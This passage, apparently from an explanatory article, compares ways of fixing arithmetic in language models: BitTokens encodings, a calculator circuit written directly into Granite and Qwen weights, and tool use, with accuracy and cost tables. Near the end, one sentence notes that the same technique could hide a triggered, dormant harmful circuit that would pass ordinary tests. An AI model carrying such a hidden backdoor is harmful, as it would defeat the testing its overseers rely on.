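To test the encodings, the group trained small models from scratch on 30 million problems for each task and ordinary web text. Models using BitTokens reached nearly perfect accuracy on comparison, addition, multiplication and division, and their predictions of ordinary text did not get worse. Models using FoNE learned addition but had difficulty with multiplication and division, and those using xVal did poorly on every task.

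One token per digit worked better than BitTokens when models had to average a list, probably because writing an answer digit by digit gives the model several passes to compute it. Models did poorly on powers and standard deviations with every encoding. BitTokens errors can also be large, because one wrong bit near the front changes the number substantially.

Using BitTokens in a commercial model would require training it with a new number token and a new output component. The developers would also need a program to find the numbers in ordinary text, which Kreitner and colleagues leave for future work. This could be difficult, because the encoding gives 9.1 and 9.10 the same vector even when they refer to different software versions.

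*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder that could avoid this problem. It combines waves with periods from 0.001 to 10^12, the number's sign, and its size on a logarithmic scale. One version adds the result to the ordinary text tokens instead of replacing them. The model would then receive the value of 9.10 along with its written form.

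### Building a calculator into the weights

Sah took the opposite approach and left the model's existing weights and number tokens in place. The method adds an exact calculator to a pretrained model by working out the necessary weights directly, without training. It uses two small open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, and works roughly as follows:

1. At each token position, the residual stream of both models holds 2,560 numbers. Sah adds 1,140 more in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The original weights don't read the new entries, and the calculator's weights read only those.
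2. When the model reads a digit or an operator, its token writes the corresponding value into the new entries.
3. At the equals sign, added connections bring together the digits of both numbers and the operator.
4. Added MLP neurons compute the total for each column and the carries. A column total above 9.5 produces a carry, for example.
5. The calculator raises the logits of the correct answer tokens one after another. It then switches off, and the original model continues the text.

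The main difficulty is that the model rescales its whole vector before each layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold. A stored 7 might arrive as 1.4 or as 70. The calculator therefore also stores a reference value of 1, which undergoes the same rescaling. If the factor is λ, then

(λ × 7) / (λ × 1) = 7

so dividing one by the other recovers the digit. The added neurons approximate this division.

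Widening the vector also changes the average that the model uses for rescaling, which would disturb its ordinary language processing. Sah corrects for this by multiplying the original scaling weights by √(*d*/(*d* + *K*)), where *d* is the original width and *K* the number of added entries. For Granite this factor is √(2560/3700), or about 0.83. Without the correction, accuracy on the ARC science questions fell from 77.3% to 57.5% in Granite and from 93.0% to 38.5% in Qwen.

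#### How accurate it is

The test had 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications of positive and negative whole numbers with up to six digits. Sah reports accuracies of 99.17% for Granite and 100% for Qwen, but these figures count only the digits the calculator produces. The next table also gives the accuracy of the first complete whole number in the output, which is closer to what a user would see.

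| Measure | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, first whole number | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Calculator's own digits | 99.17% | 100% |
| First whole number with the calculator | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| First whole number, 3,000 problems in eight formats | 94.07% | 96.60% |

The difference arises after the calculator switches off. For 9 × −498,202, Qwen's calculator correctly produced −4483818, but the original model then appended a 0. This happened mainly with bare equations, because the words around an equation in a sentence make it clearer where the number ends.

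The errors in Granite's own calculator come from rounding. In one variant of the circuit, 16-bit arithmetic gave 251,448 for 4,262 × 59, which is 10 too small, because rounding put a column total on the wrong side of a carry threshold. Running the calculator in 32-bit arithmetic removed these errors.

For comparison, Sah trained low-rank adapters with 6 to 7 million weights on 12,800 calculations. With the adapters, accuracy was 42.2% in Granite and 61.7% in Qwen. The same table lists the original Qwen at 73.7%, so the adapter apparently made it worse. Sah elsewhere reports 47.33% for the original Qwen, perhaps because the test sets differ. Either way, the adapter is a weak baseline, and its scores are little evidence of what well-tuned training could achieve. A better control, which added the same number of entries to the vector without the calculator, left accuracy almost unchanged.

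#### What it leaves unrepaired

The calculator doesn't compare numbers, so it can't correct the answer about 9.8 and 9.11. It doesn't accept decimals, chains of operations, brackets or numbers with commas, and it multiplies only when the two factors have at most seven digits in total. It can't divide either. Sah simulated a separate divider, which was right for all 10,000 pairs tested in 32-bit arithmetic but only 56.1% in 16-bit.

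Exact arithmetic raised accuracy on GSM8K word problems only slightly, from 73.16% to 74.15% in Granite and from 75.59% to 76.35% in Qwen. The calculator stays off when an amount has a dollar sign, as many amounts in GSM8K do, and it can't help when the model chooses the wrong calculation.

Exact arithmetic can even do harm, as it did in an earlier version of the calculator for Granite. This version wrote answers one digit at a time, although Granite's tokenizer normally groups up to three digits. On 60 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 68.33% to 36.67%, with 19 new errors. In 18 of them, the calculator's results were correct, but the rest of the model misread them. For example, after the calculator wrote 64 as two tokens, Granite gave its final answer as 6.4.

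To confirm the cause, Sah gave the original Granite the same text and changed only how it was split into tokens. The model wrote that the result was wrong when 1,250 arrived as four separate digits, but continued correctly when it arrived as "1" and "250". Writing answers in Granite's usual digit groups brought GSM8K accuracy back to 70%. So even a calculator designed without regard to the model's learned arithmetic must still output numbers in a form the model has learned to process.

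The additions also make the models slower and larger. In the most efficient version, Granite needed 16% more memory and took 36% longer to process a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Qwen needed 34% more memory and 49% more time. Language ability barely changed, with pooled accuracy on 4,392 questions shifting by less than half a point in either model. The calculator never switched on in 10,400 unrelated prompts. Sah points out that someone could use the same technique to hide harmful behaviour, because a circuit that stays inactive until its trigger appears would pass ordinary tests.

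All these results come from one independent researcher's unreviewed preprint, dated November 2026. Designing the calculator required detailed knowledge of the models' tokenizers and architecture, such as how the models rescale vectors, but not of how either model had learned to add. The calculator bypasses that learned mechanism instead of correcting it.

### Comparing the routes

The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so they show what each approach can achieve on its own task but can't be used to rank the approaches.

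| Route | Accuracy | Scope | Cost | Side effects | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written working | GPT-5: 14.2% → 97.8% on long multiplication | Anything the model can split into steps | Up to 30,000 tokens per calculation | Can repeat a faulty rule | None of the model's internals |
| Calculator, no extra training | Qwen2.5-7B: 36.9% → 64.2% | Anything the model can express as code | A pause for each call | Slightly worse on GSM8K | None |
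| Calculator, after training | Qwen2.5-7B: 98.6% | Same | About 66,000 training questions | Less varied output | None |
| Automatic calculator program | 100% on short whole-number calculations | Expressions already in the text | Very low | Needs a program outside the model | How expressions appear in text |
| BitTokens | Nearly perfect in small models | Comparison and single calculations | Training with a new encoding | Loses the difference between 9.1 and 9.10 | Number formats and network design |
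| Sah's added circuit | 97.08% and 99.50% | Whole numbers; no division or comparison | 16–34% more memory, slower processing | Extra digits after some answers | Architecture and tokenizer |

For a calculation that already appears in the text, a circuit-based repair would have to improve on a short program that gives exact answers and takes almost no compute. A repair is more likely to be useful when the model has to compare numbers without writing out the comparison, for example when it summarises a table and calls one price higher than another. The model may not call a tool in such cases, and thousands of tokens of working would be excessive. BitTokens might also help, but only in a newly trained model. Repairing an existing model's comparison circuit could correct these errors without adding tokens, if the repair worked on numbers and wordings it had not been fitted to.
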